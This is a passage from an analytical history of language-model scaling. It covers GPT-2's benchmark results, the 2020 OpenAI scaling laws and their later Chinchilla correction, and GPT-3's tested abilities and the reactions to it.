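Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 17.5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.5 equally likely words. The largest GPT-2 model beat the previous best on seven of eight language-modeling datasets, including some on which the earlier systems had been trained.

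The results on practical tasks were much weaker. GPT-2 scored 55 on a test of conversational questions about a document, compared with 89 for people, and it often seemed to use crude rules such as answering a "who" question with any name in the text. When the team added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, the model produced something that looked like a summary. These summaries averaged 21.4 on the standard measure, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Copying the first three sentences scored 31.6.

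GPT-2 translated English into French slightly worse than a program that replaced each word using an automatically built dictionary, which confirms Amodei's later account to Midha of how bad it was. It did better from French into English, scoring 11.5 BLEU, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. Even this result surprised the team, because it had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

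The model answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly. The smallest model did no better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question, which was right 1% of the time. Systems that could look up documents answered 30 to 50% correctly. Radford took the same test and got 14 out of 100, or 17 by his own more forgiving count.

The GPT-2 paper concluded that the model's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able". OpenAI also reported that getting a good sample took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable, but the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

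OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest version at once, the 345-million-parameter version in May and the full model in November. In the May update, OpenAI judged the risk of each version partly by how easily it generated coherent text. The release schedule is evidence that people at OpenAI saw a model's size as a rough guide to its abilities.

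### From novels to the web

Amodei counted the breadth of the data among his seven factors, and his example was the move from fiction to web text. He told Patel that OpenAI had checked for generalization by measuring how well its models predicted other kinds of writing.

His most striking example of what GPT-2 gained is a list of houses with their sizes and prices. Given such a list, he said, the model would continue the pattern and in effect perform a linear regression, a standard way to fit a straight line through data. Its performance was "not great", but it had never seen that particular list. The example matters because a model cannot answer by recalling a fact and has to find the relation between the numbers in the list.

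The GPT-2 paper reports no test of this kind, and Amodei gave no error figures, so it is hard to judge how good the regression was. A model that copied the price of the most similar house would also look roughly right.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) tested a related ability in a GPT-2-sized network. It pre-trained the network on web text with the concept of zero filtered out, then trained it on a set of problems and tested it on ones involving zero. The network struggled when the training problems contained no zeros. With 64 examples containing zero, or 0.64% of the training problems, it passed 60% accuracy, and with 1,024 it passed 90%. A network without language pre-training consistently needed more examples, so in this case pre-training made the new concept easier to learn but did not remove the need for examples. However, the network learned from the examples by changing its weights,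 whereas the houses were only in GPT-2's input.

### What the results supported in 2019

The four GPT-2 models are good evidence that size helps, because they were trained on the same text and had nearly the same design. They are better evidence than the Dota run, during which OpenAI changed the game and the network.

GPT-2 predicted unseen text about as well as the text it had trained on, and its predictions of both improved as the model grew. Even the largest version was therefore underfitting WebText, whereas AlexNet's problem had been overfitting. A larger model could be expected to capture more of the structure in the text.

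The shape of the trend was less clear. Radford and colleagues wrote that performance improved log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the model's size adds about the same amount. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) repeated this description. But on LAMBADA, each doubling added about six percentage points of accuracy at the small end, then four, then three. On the children's books, the largest model did slightly worse than the next largest. The loss on Wikipedia articles fell more evenly, by about 0.23, 0.16 and 0.23 per doubling. Someone forecasting the performance of a model ten times larger could have drawn several different curves through these points.

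It was also impossible to say how much of the difference between GPT-1 and GPT-2 came from size, because the amount of text, its variety and the number of parameters had all increased together. The smallest GPT-2 was the same size as GPT-1, so comparing the two would have shown the effect of the new data, but the GPT-2 paper does not give GPT-1's scores on the same zero-shot tests. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters only on novels would have shown the effect of size, but a network that large would probably have overfitted, since GPT-1 had already gone through its billion words 100 times. The smallest GPT-2's failure on factual questions does show that broad data was not enough by itself.

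Later experiments separated these factors and mostly support Amodei's emphasis on variety. *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019) varied model size and data size separately in GPT-2-type models and found that restricting either one hurt performance on new tasks. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained small transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers. The deeper models learned faster, but all of them failed to recall facts in unfamiliar contexts when the training data had very little variety. These were tiny models trained on artificial data, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2.

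*Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) offers a possible reason why GPT-1 did so well after training on a narrow collection of books. When researchers reduced the variety of words and sentence structures in the training text but kept the same topics, models did just as well after fine-tuning but worse in zero-shot tests. GPT-1 set all its records after fine-tuning, while GPT-2 set its records without it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-1's novels and GPT-2's web pages also differ in their topics. Whether diverse data helps was still an open question in 2022, when *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* described the benefit as something earlier work had "suggested" and set out to test it.

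Larger models might also have scored better simply because they had memorized more of the web. Radford and colleagues checked for this in 2019 by searching WebText for eight-word sequences from the test sets. On average, 3.2% of the sequences appeared there, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own training sets. Removing every overlapping example from LAMBADA lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found, in a different family of models, that a tenfold increase in size raised the share of training text a model could reproduce by 19 percentage points. Memorization and generalization both grow with scale, so an improvement on a test needs a check like the one on LAMBADA.

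The 2017 suggestion that next-step prediction would work beyond text also held up. OpenAI's *Image GPT* used GPT-2's architecture to predict images as sequences. After fine-tuning, the model correctly sorted 99% of the small photographs in a standard ten-category test. It needed significantly more compute than the best image networks because the team had deliberately kept an architecture designed for language.

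When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it hypothesized that performance on tasks such as translation would "increase further with more compute and data", because those tasks are part of general language modeling. The GPT-2 paper connected this to measurements that Joel Hestness and colleagues had published in 2017 of how error falls as models and datasets grow. The paper's own results were much noisier, but they suggested that similar trends continued beyond a billion parameters. Neither the announcement nor the paper said how much better a model ten times larger would be.

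## The 2020 scaling-law experiments

In January 2020, eleven months after GPT-2, OpenAI researchers published formulas for how much language models should improve as they grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted the formulas to transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The formulas let OpenAI estimate, by one measure, how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. Microsoft had invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI six months earlier, so the publication cannot explain why OpenAI committed itself to scale, although OpenAI's leaders may have seen early results.

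### A rule for batch sizes

Three of the authors, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, had used the same approach on a narrower question in December 2018. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* examined the best batch size, which is the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment of its weights. Batch size limits how many GPUs can usefully work on one run, because the GPUs divide the batch between them. Researchers mostly chose it by trial and error, and nobody could explain why Dota training could use batches of more than a million time steps when image recognition was limited to thousands or tens of thousands of photographs.

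Each training example implies a slightly different change to the weights. The average of these changes over all possible examples is the true gradient, G, which is the best direction for lowering the loss. A batch gives only an estimate of G, and a larger batch gives a better one. The noise scale measures how much the individual examples disagree, compared with the size of their average:

$$B_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\text{total variance of the individual changes}}{|G|^2}$$

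According to the theory, the progress a network makes in one step with a batch of size B is

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{greatest possible progress}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 gives 9% of the greatest possible progress per step, a batch of 1,000 gives 50%, and a batch of 10,000 gives 91%. Up to a batch size of about 1,000, adding GPUs speeds up training almost in proportion. Well beyond that, most of the extra compute is wasted.

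To test this, the team trained networks at many batch sizes on each task and found the critical batch size, the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. They compared this value with the noise scale, which they could measure in a single run.

| Task | Critical batch size, measured | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 200 images | 900 |
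| ImageNet photographs | 15,000 images | 30,000 |
| Predicting text with an LSTM | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 |
| Atari games | 400–8,000 frames | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota, one hero a side | 3,000,000 frames | 300,000 |
| Dota, five heroes a side | Not measured; above 8,000,000 | 24,000,000 |

The figures are averages over a training run. The noise scale usually predicted the batch size to within a factor of ten, across batch sizes ranging from tens to millions. It did worst on a small network that learned to reproduce photographs of house numbers, predicting 2 when the measured value was 40. Five-hero Dota did not test the prediction, because repeating that training at different batch sizes would have taken too much computation. The 8 million listed for it is a lower bound taken from the batch sizes already in use.

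This study had led the Dota team to hope for a speedup proportional to batch size. Its measurements suggest why the team fell well short of that early in training. The noise scale was only 100,000 at the start of five-hero training, so very large batches would have been mostly wasted until later.

Harder tasks tended to have larger noise scales, so training on them could use more GPUs at once. The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that of the Atari games, but training a Dota program did not take nearly a thousand times as many steps. McCandlish and colleagues therefore suggested that much of the extra computation for more powerful models could run in parallel. This mattered at a laboratory whose research director thought breakthroughs came only from runs of seven to ten days.

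The study also showed the group that one easily measured quantity could predict how training would behave on very different tasks. They wrote that they wanted to understand in general how learning scales with compute and data, and noted that Hestness's group at Baidu had studied the same question in 2017 by looking at model size.

### Three power laws

The team extended GPT-2's WebText dataset with ten more months of Reddit links, bringing it to about 23 billion tokens. Most of the models processed 1,024 tokens at a time and trained for 250,000 steps on batches of about 524,000 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the dataset. The team varied the number of parameters, the amount of text (from 22 million tokens to 23 billion) and the shape of the network.

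The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding the model back:

| Quantity | Formula for the loss | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.84 | About 9,000-fold |
| Tokens of training text, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.80 | About 1,500-fold |
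| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss × 0.89 | About 1,000,000-fold |

The parameter formula describes models trained on plenty of text until they stop improving. The data formula describes a large model whose training stops when it begins to overfit. The compute formula assumes that researchers choose the best model size for each amount of compute and use an efficient batch size. Without adjusting for batch size, the compute exponent was 0.057.

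N leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns each of the 50,257 possible tokens into a list of numbers. Leaving them out made the curves much cleaner but later turned out to be one source of a serious error.

Because the compute exponent is 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by about 0.79. The formula gives these values:

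| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (about what GPT-1 used) | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the standard length took about 14 petaflop/s-days, so the last two rows extrapolate well beyond most of the experiments.

The fits covered about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little more than two in the amount of text. Power laws fitted better than logarithms, and the curves showed no sign of leveling off at the top of these ranges. Kaplan and colleagues left out one-layer networks, which produced a lump in the compute curve, and the largest models that had not finished training. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, none of which were in the training data. The loss on these fell in parallel with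 the loss on WebText-style pages, which was some evidence that the gains from larger models were not limited to the collection they were trained on.

### The case for spending heavily

A sceptic could use the same numbers to argue against large models, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The researchers themselves wrote that power laws mean diminishing returns.

But the loss of a language model cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. "The cat sat on the" could end in "mat" or "sofa", for instance. Only the loss above this unknown minimum can be reduced, so an 11% cut in the total loss is a larger percentage cut in the reducible part. If the minimum were 1.5, for example, increasing compute from 10 petaflop/s-days to 100 would remove about 30% of the reducible loss.

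Modest reductions in loss had also accompanied large gains in ability. From the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest, accuracy on LAMBADA rose by 17 percentage points, while loss on Wikipedia articles fell by 21%, about what the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

Reliability was probably the strongest reason to scale. A new algorithm might fail completely, whereas a laboratory could use the formula to predict roughly what loss its money would buy. OpenAI could also spend far more on language models before matching what it had already spent on Dota. But to think a lower loss was worth the money, a laboratory had to believe that abilities would keep improving as loss fell, which the formula did not show.

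### Why the extra compute went to model size

With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less. Kaplan and colleagues worked out the best division from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps:

$$L = \left(\frac{6.5 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2{,}100}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Ten times as many training steps reduce the second term by about 83%, while ten times as many parameters reduce the first by only 16%. After a fairly short period of training, most of the remaining loss comes from the first term, which only a larger model can reduce.

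The team concluded that researchers should train larger models and stop when the loss is still about 10% above the value the model would eventually reach. They estimated that researchers usually trained to within about 2% of that value. Reaching the same loss by stopping earlier would require a model 2.7 times larger but use 65% less compute.

The best size therefore grew almost as fast as the budget:

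$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad \text{training tokens} \propto C^{0.27}$$

With ten times the compute, a laboratory should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. The number of training steps would hardly grow, because the useful batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls 13%, so larger batches use nearly all of the additional text. A run with a thousand times the compute would need about 1.2 times as many steps and could take a similar time if enough GPUs shared the work.

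This advice suited OpenAI, which found GPUs easier to buy than good text. The team summed it up by writing that "big models may be more important than big data". They recommended stopping training early, but admitted in a list of caveats that they had not tried higher learning rates, meaning larger changes to the weights at each step, in such runs.

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues) reported similar curves for other kinds of data. The paper credits Amodei with advocating a broad study, so by then someone who already believed in scaling was deciding where to look for it next.

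The team used transformers throughout and changed little besides the training data and the proportions of the network. The models predicted the pixels of photographs, the frames of short videos, images together with their captions, or the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. Except in the case of language, the best formula had an additional term:

$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

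Here x is the model size or the compute, x₀ is a constant, and L_∞ is a floor below which the loss cannot fall. For instance, a model that predicts fair coin tosses cannot get its loss below 0.69, however large it is.

| Data | Floor | Exponent α for compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Too far away to estimate | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Photographs, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
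| Photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The part of the loss above the floor fell faster for images than the total loss did for language. For the smallest photographs, ten times the compute removed about 35% of this excess loss. Models with around a billion parameters predicted these photographs almost as well as any model could. Larger images would need far larger models to come as close.

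Henighan and colleagues interpreted the floor as the randomness of the data, and any loss above it as what the model had yet to learn. Their mathematics results show that this interpretation does not always hold. The answer to a mathematics problem contains no randomness, so the floor should be zero, but fitting the loss against compute gave a floor of 0.14, and fitting it against model size gave 0.28. These test problems were harder than the ones in training, so the floor probably reflected a failure to generalize.

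The best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data tested, which surprised the team. This seemed to strongly confirm the advice to put most new compute into larger models.

### The gap between loss and ability

Neither scaling-law paper predicts which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, where a smooth curve for the whole economy doesn't show which technologies will drive it.

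The difficulty comes partly from averaging. Suppose that one token in every 10,000 requires multiplication. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. Average loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so it would not reveal that the model had learned to multiply.

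The second 2020 study tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on simple questions. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, but a user would have seen wrong answers and then, at some size, right ones. Asked for six times four, the smallest models favored small numbers like those in the question, somewhat larger ones began to favor multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. Asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, mid-sized models answered George Washington both times, and only larger ones distinguished the two.

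A model can also keep improving when its loss has almost stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to sort photographs into categories. Classification error kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pixels had almost reached its floor. They concluded that the last small reductions in loss captured much of the images' meaningful content.

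In 2020, an OpenAI researcher could estimate fairly well the loss of a model trained with a hundred times more compute, but could not predict whether it would be able to do arithmetic or write programs. Amodei's surprise that GPT-3 could write Python is consistent with this. The belief that scaling would keep producing useful abilities relied on a pattern seen in GPT-1 and GPT-2 and on the reasoning that better prediction requires better understanding. Henighan and colleagues conjectured that "perhaps many capabilities simply lie on a spectrum" that scale can unlock.

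### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on model size turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis at DeepMind with more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. Using this and two other methods, they found that the best model size grew as the 0.46 to 0.50 power of compute, so parameters and training text should grow in about equal proportion.

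| Increase in compute | 2020 advice: parameters | 2020 advice: text | 2022 advice: parameters | 2022 advice: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| 100-fold | × 29 | × 3.5 | × 10 | × 10 |

DeepMind tested the result by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

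| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | – | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 exam subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind had also improved the training algorithm and slightly changed how it divided text into tokens, and it had only these two runs at large scale. Still, these small changes are unlikely to explain such a broad gain.

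By this standard GPT-3 was badly undertrained. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens (they gave both 3.7 trillion and 4.2 trillion), but OpenAI had used 300 billion. Other laboratories had also trained large models on too little data. MT-NLG, the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues listed, had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens.

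Part of the 2020 error came from the way OpenAI measured short runs. During training, the learning rate gradually falls to zero, which lets a network's weights settle. OpenAI used the same schedule for all model sizes, with the rate reaching zero after about 131 billion tokens. To estimate a model's loss with less text, the team used its loss partway through the run, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann's group thought this method, along with the small size of most of OpenAI's models, had contributed to the advice to favor size over text.

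Two later studies found further causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the 2020 setup and got an exponent of 0.88, the 2020 value before the batch-size correction. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered it to 0.70, and also correcting the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. OpenAI had used a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which would have taken up a large part of the best training run for a small model.

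*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) simulated 20 small models using DeepMind's formula for the loss, left embeddings out of the parameter count as OpenAI had, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73. Embeddings are a large share of the parameters in small models, equal to all the others combined at a size of roughly 10 million. Leaving them out therefore makes model size appear to grow faster than it does.

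Like the January study, the October 2020 study left out the embeddings and used a standard learning-rate warmup and decay, so some of their agreement probably came from the shared method. The agreement across images, video and mathematics was therefore weaker confirmation than it seemed.

The formulas in the 2020 papers contradicted each other. If the amount of training text grows only as the 0.27 power of compute, the data formula implies that the loss can fall no faster than about the 0.03 power of compute, but the compute formula has it falling as the 0.050 power. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and calculated that the formulas had to break down at around a trillion parameters, or sooner. If text grows as the square root of compute, as DeepMind later recommended, the data formula gives an exponent of 0.0475, and the contradiction nearly disappears.

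### Scaling laws by 2026

The 2022 correction is also limited, because it leaves out the cost of running a model after training. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter while looking for the best model for a fixed training budget. Henighan and colleagues had noted in 2020 that the best model may be somewhat smaller once researchers count the cost of running it, so a company that expects many users has a reason to train a small model for longer.

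Researchers are also still changing the formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas only to runs with a single ratio of text to model size, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. On average, the 2020 formula accounted for about 50% of the variation in those other runs, and DeepMind's for 78%. *Skaling* (2026) combined the two formulas. On one large set of runs, the combination had an error of 0.41 within the fitted range, compared with 0.77 for DeepMind's formula. It barely helped on the most distant predictions, where its error was 2.32, against 2.46 for DeepMind's.

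That last comparison matters most to a laboratory planning a much larger model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises readers to treat a scaling law as a local empirical model, since its slope differs from one setting to another. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) expressed a physicist's hope for more general laws, comparing its formulas to the ideal gas law, which holds regardless of most details of the gas.

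### How the four claims stand

The experiments are consistent with the first two of the four claims in the belief in scaling. More compute does improve results, and the Chinchilla correction strengthened this claim by showing that laboratories had been getting less from their compute than they could. The second claim, that improvement is predictable, holds only in a narrower form. A laboratory can predict a larger model's loss if it keeps the same method and does not extrapolate too far, but it cannot predict the model's abilities this way. The 2020 team's recommended model size was also a prediction, and it was wrong.

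The evidence only partly supported the claim that compute matters more than new ideas. In the January 2020 experiments, a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Much of the effort researchers had put into choosing such shapes may not have mattered. The kind of network did matter, however. LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. And Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain over Gopher on the exam questions came mainly from an idea about how to use the same compute better.

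None of these experiments tested the claim that existing methods would reach human-level AI. The mathematics study came closest, by giving models problems harder than any they had trained on. Larger models did better on these problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better, since small and large models with the same training loss did about equally well.

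## GPT-3 as a test of the curves

The largest model Kaplan and colleagues used to fit their formulas had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion. If the power law had broken down between those sizes, OpenAI's largest training run would have produced a model little better than much cheaper ones.

### Who argued for it and what it cost

The best record of the decision is the list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues credited Kaplan and McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. Amodei designed and led the research. The team also thanked David Luan, who then ran engineering at OpenAI, for "initial support in scaling up this project", and two safety researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Paul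 Christiano, for early discussions about scaling language models. They did not name anyone who approved the spending or argued against it.

Karen Hao later wrote in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI gave Radford more compute after GPT-1 because he had shown that the idea was worth pursuing, and that his work fit with a safety project under Amodei. The passage appears in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Her account is consistent with a September 2019 paper in which Amodei, Radford and others used reinforcement learning to fine-tune GPT-2 on people's ratings of its text. Teaching a model human preferences through language requires a model that handles language well, so part of the case for larger models probably came from safety research.

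Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That is 132 times the compute used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model in the same experiment, and nearly five times what OpenAI used to update the weights of its Dota program. According to the January formula, 132 times the compute should reduce the loss by about 22%. OpenAI did not publish the cost, but Lambda, which rents out GPUs, estimated at the time that the run would have cost about $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices.

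OpenAI has not published a list of the projects that went without hardware. If Big Technology is right that GPT-3 received 50 to 60% of the company's compute, OpenAI's other projects shared the rest. These included the robotics work that OpenAI ended that October, but not the Dota run, which was already over.

The clearest sacrifices were within language research. The team changed GPT-2's design only in how some layers computed attention, although other laboratories had found several improvements in the previous two years. Brown and colleagues thought it "very likely" that these would have helped, and conjectured that a large model able to read text in both directions would do better than GPT-3 after fine-tuning. Google's T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, had taken about 380 petaflop/s-days to train. With the compute it used for GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained nine models on that scale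 and compared different designs.

### Eight models on the same text

OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment isolated the effect of size better than comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2 did.

The GPT-3 team followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues in training such large models on so little text. The GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model one-eighth its size, because Facebook had trained RoBERTa on 2 trillion tokens. The team also measured the noise scale during training to help choose batch sizes, as McCandlish's 2018 study recommended.

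Sixty percent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Since much of it is junk, the team trained a classifier to recognize pages resembling WebText and other curated sources, and kept mostly those. The rest of the mix was an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. Training went through most of the better sources two or three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

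The team added six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, to compare loss with the formula. The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure". Elsewhere, the researchers said the curve might bend slightly at the end. A small bend would fit the Chinchilla finding that GPT-3 was undertrained.

### What the larger models could do

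Brown and colleagues tested the models mainly by few-shot learning. They put 10 to 100 solved examples of a task into the prompt, followed by a new case, and did not update the weights. For most tasks, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size, and the examples helped larger models more. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, presenting the task as fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%.

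The two largest models differed most on arithmetic.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | About half right | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | Under 10% | 29.2% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, on a deliberately hard test (chance is 33%) | About 33% | 40.2% |
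| Readers' accuracy at spotting its news articles (chance is 50%) | 55% | 52% |

GPT-3 had probably not memorized the sums in its arithmetic test. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the test's three-digit addition problems and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

For the news test, the team gave about 80 people per model a quiz of 25 short articles, half written by people and half by the model. Readers identified the smallest model's work 76% of the time. Accuracy generally fell as the models grew, though the 760-million-parameter model was easier to spot than a model half its size.

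GPT-3 remained weak at comparing two pieces of text. Asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the question did not help. On reading questions from Chinese high-school English exams it scored 46.8%, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. No model could reverse the letters of a word, a task made harder because a token usually covers several letters and the models never saw them individually. In informal tests, the researchers found that GPT-3 also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

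### Why insiders counted it as a successful prediction

OpenAI's earlier large projects, the Dota program and the robot hand, had produced surprises or missed deadlines. For GPT-3, Kaplan and McCandlish had a formula for predicting the loss, which they published in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 results. OpenAI did not say when training began, so outsiders cannot tell whether early measurements from the run influenced the formula. But the formula was fitted only to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the loss could have leveled off at any point beyond that.

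A result like this is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because it is nearly always possible to find a curve that fits points already measured. It supports the claim that improvement in the loss is predictable.

The forecast about abilities was vaguer. Brown and colleagues had reasoned that if loss kept falling smoothly, it was "plausible" that few-shot learning would improve strongly. It did, but they had not predicted which tasks would improve or by how much, so almost any broad gain would have confirmed their hypothesis.

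The arithmetic scores show how hard a more precise forecast would have been. As with the question about six times four, a smooth rise in the probability of the right answer can look abrupt to a user. The scoring adds to this effect because a sum counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 46% of the time gets the whole answer right about 10% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 93% of the time gets the whole answer right about 80% of the time. OpenAI also trained nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steady improvement over that thirteenfold increase in size would look like a jump on its chart.

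The team had also tried to remove any text that overlapped with its tests from the training data, but a bug left much of it in, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. The researchers instead marked every test question that shared a run of words, usually 13, with the training text, and compared the scores with and without those questions. They marked more than half the questions on a quarter of the tests, yet most scores barely changed. They dropped the Wikipedia and children's-book tests, so GPT-2's scores on them have no GPT-3 counterpart. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-3's overall gains, though it is a reason to distrust a few individual scores.

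The experiment also used one model design, one mixture of text and one team, so it could not show whether other designs would have improved faster, which anyone who ranks compute above ideas needs to know. The tests included almost no long tasks. Most questions required a word, a number or a choice among options. The longest texts the team tested systematically were news articles of about 500 words, and over longer passages GPT-3 began to lose coherence and contradict itself. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that a larger model could plan a research project or write a large program was extrapolating beyond the tests.

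### Reactions in 2020

GPT-3's results on the LAMBADA test contradicted researchers who had predicted diminishing returns from scaling. In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Part of their evidence was that a doubling of model size between two recent systems had raised the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples in the prompt, or about 2.4 points for each doubling. With examples, it reached 86.4%.

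Their main argument, however, was that a system learning only from text lacks the experience of the world that gives language its meaning. Brown and colleagues partly agreed, and cited them when listing this lack of grounding among GPT-3's limitations.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, criticized GPT-3 on similar grounds in MIT Technology Review that August. In one of their tests, somebody absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. OpenAI's own researchers had reported the same kind of failure, so the main disagreement was over whether a larger model would make the same mistakes, which tests of GPT-3 could not settle.

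Altman was also cautious. He wrote on Twitter in July that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still had serious weaknesses.

At a workshop on GPT-3 that researchers from OpenAI and Stanford held in October 2020, participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). OpenAI helped organize the workshop, so this was not an independent assessment. Stanford's *AI Index 2021 Annual Report* also called the effect of scale surprising, but noted that GPT-3 did not beat specialized systems on every test.

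### Amodei's doubt about the next step

Amodei, who led the project, was not sure that a still larger GPT-3 was the right thing to build next. He told Patel that GPT-3 and Anthropic's early models seemed to have "really grasped the essence of language", so he wondered how much more scale they needed. He expected further scaling to work but thought adding other objectives might be more efficient, and he considered spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. He said he had not been prescient about this, because pre-training kept producing larger gains than he had expected.

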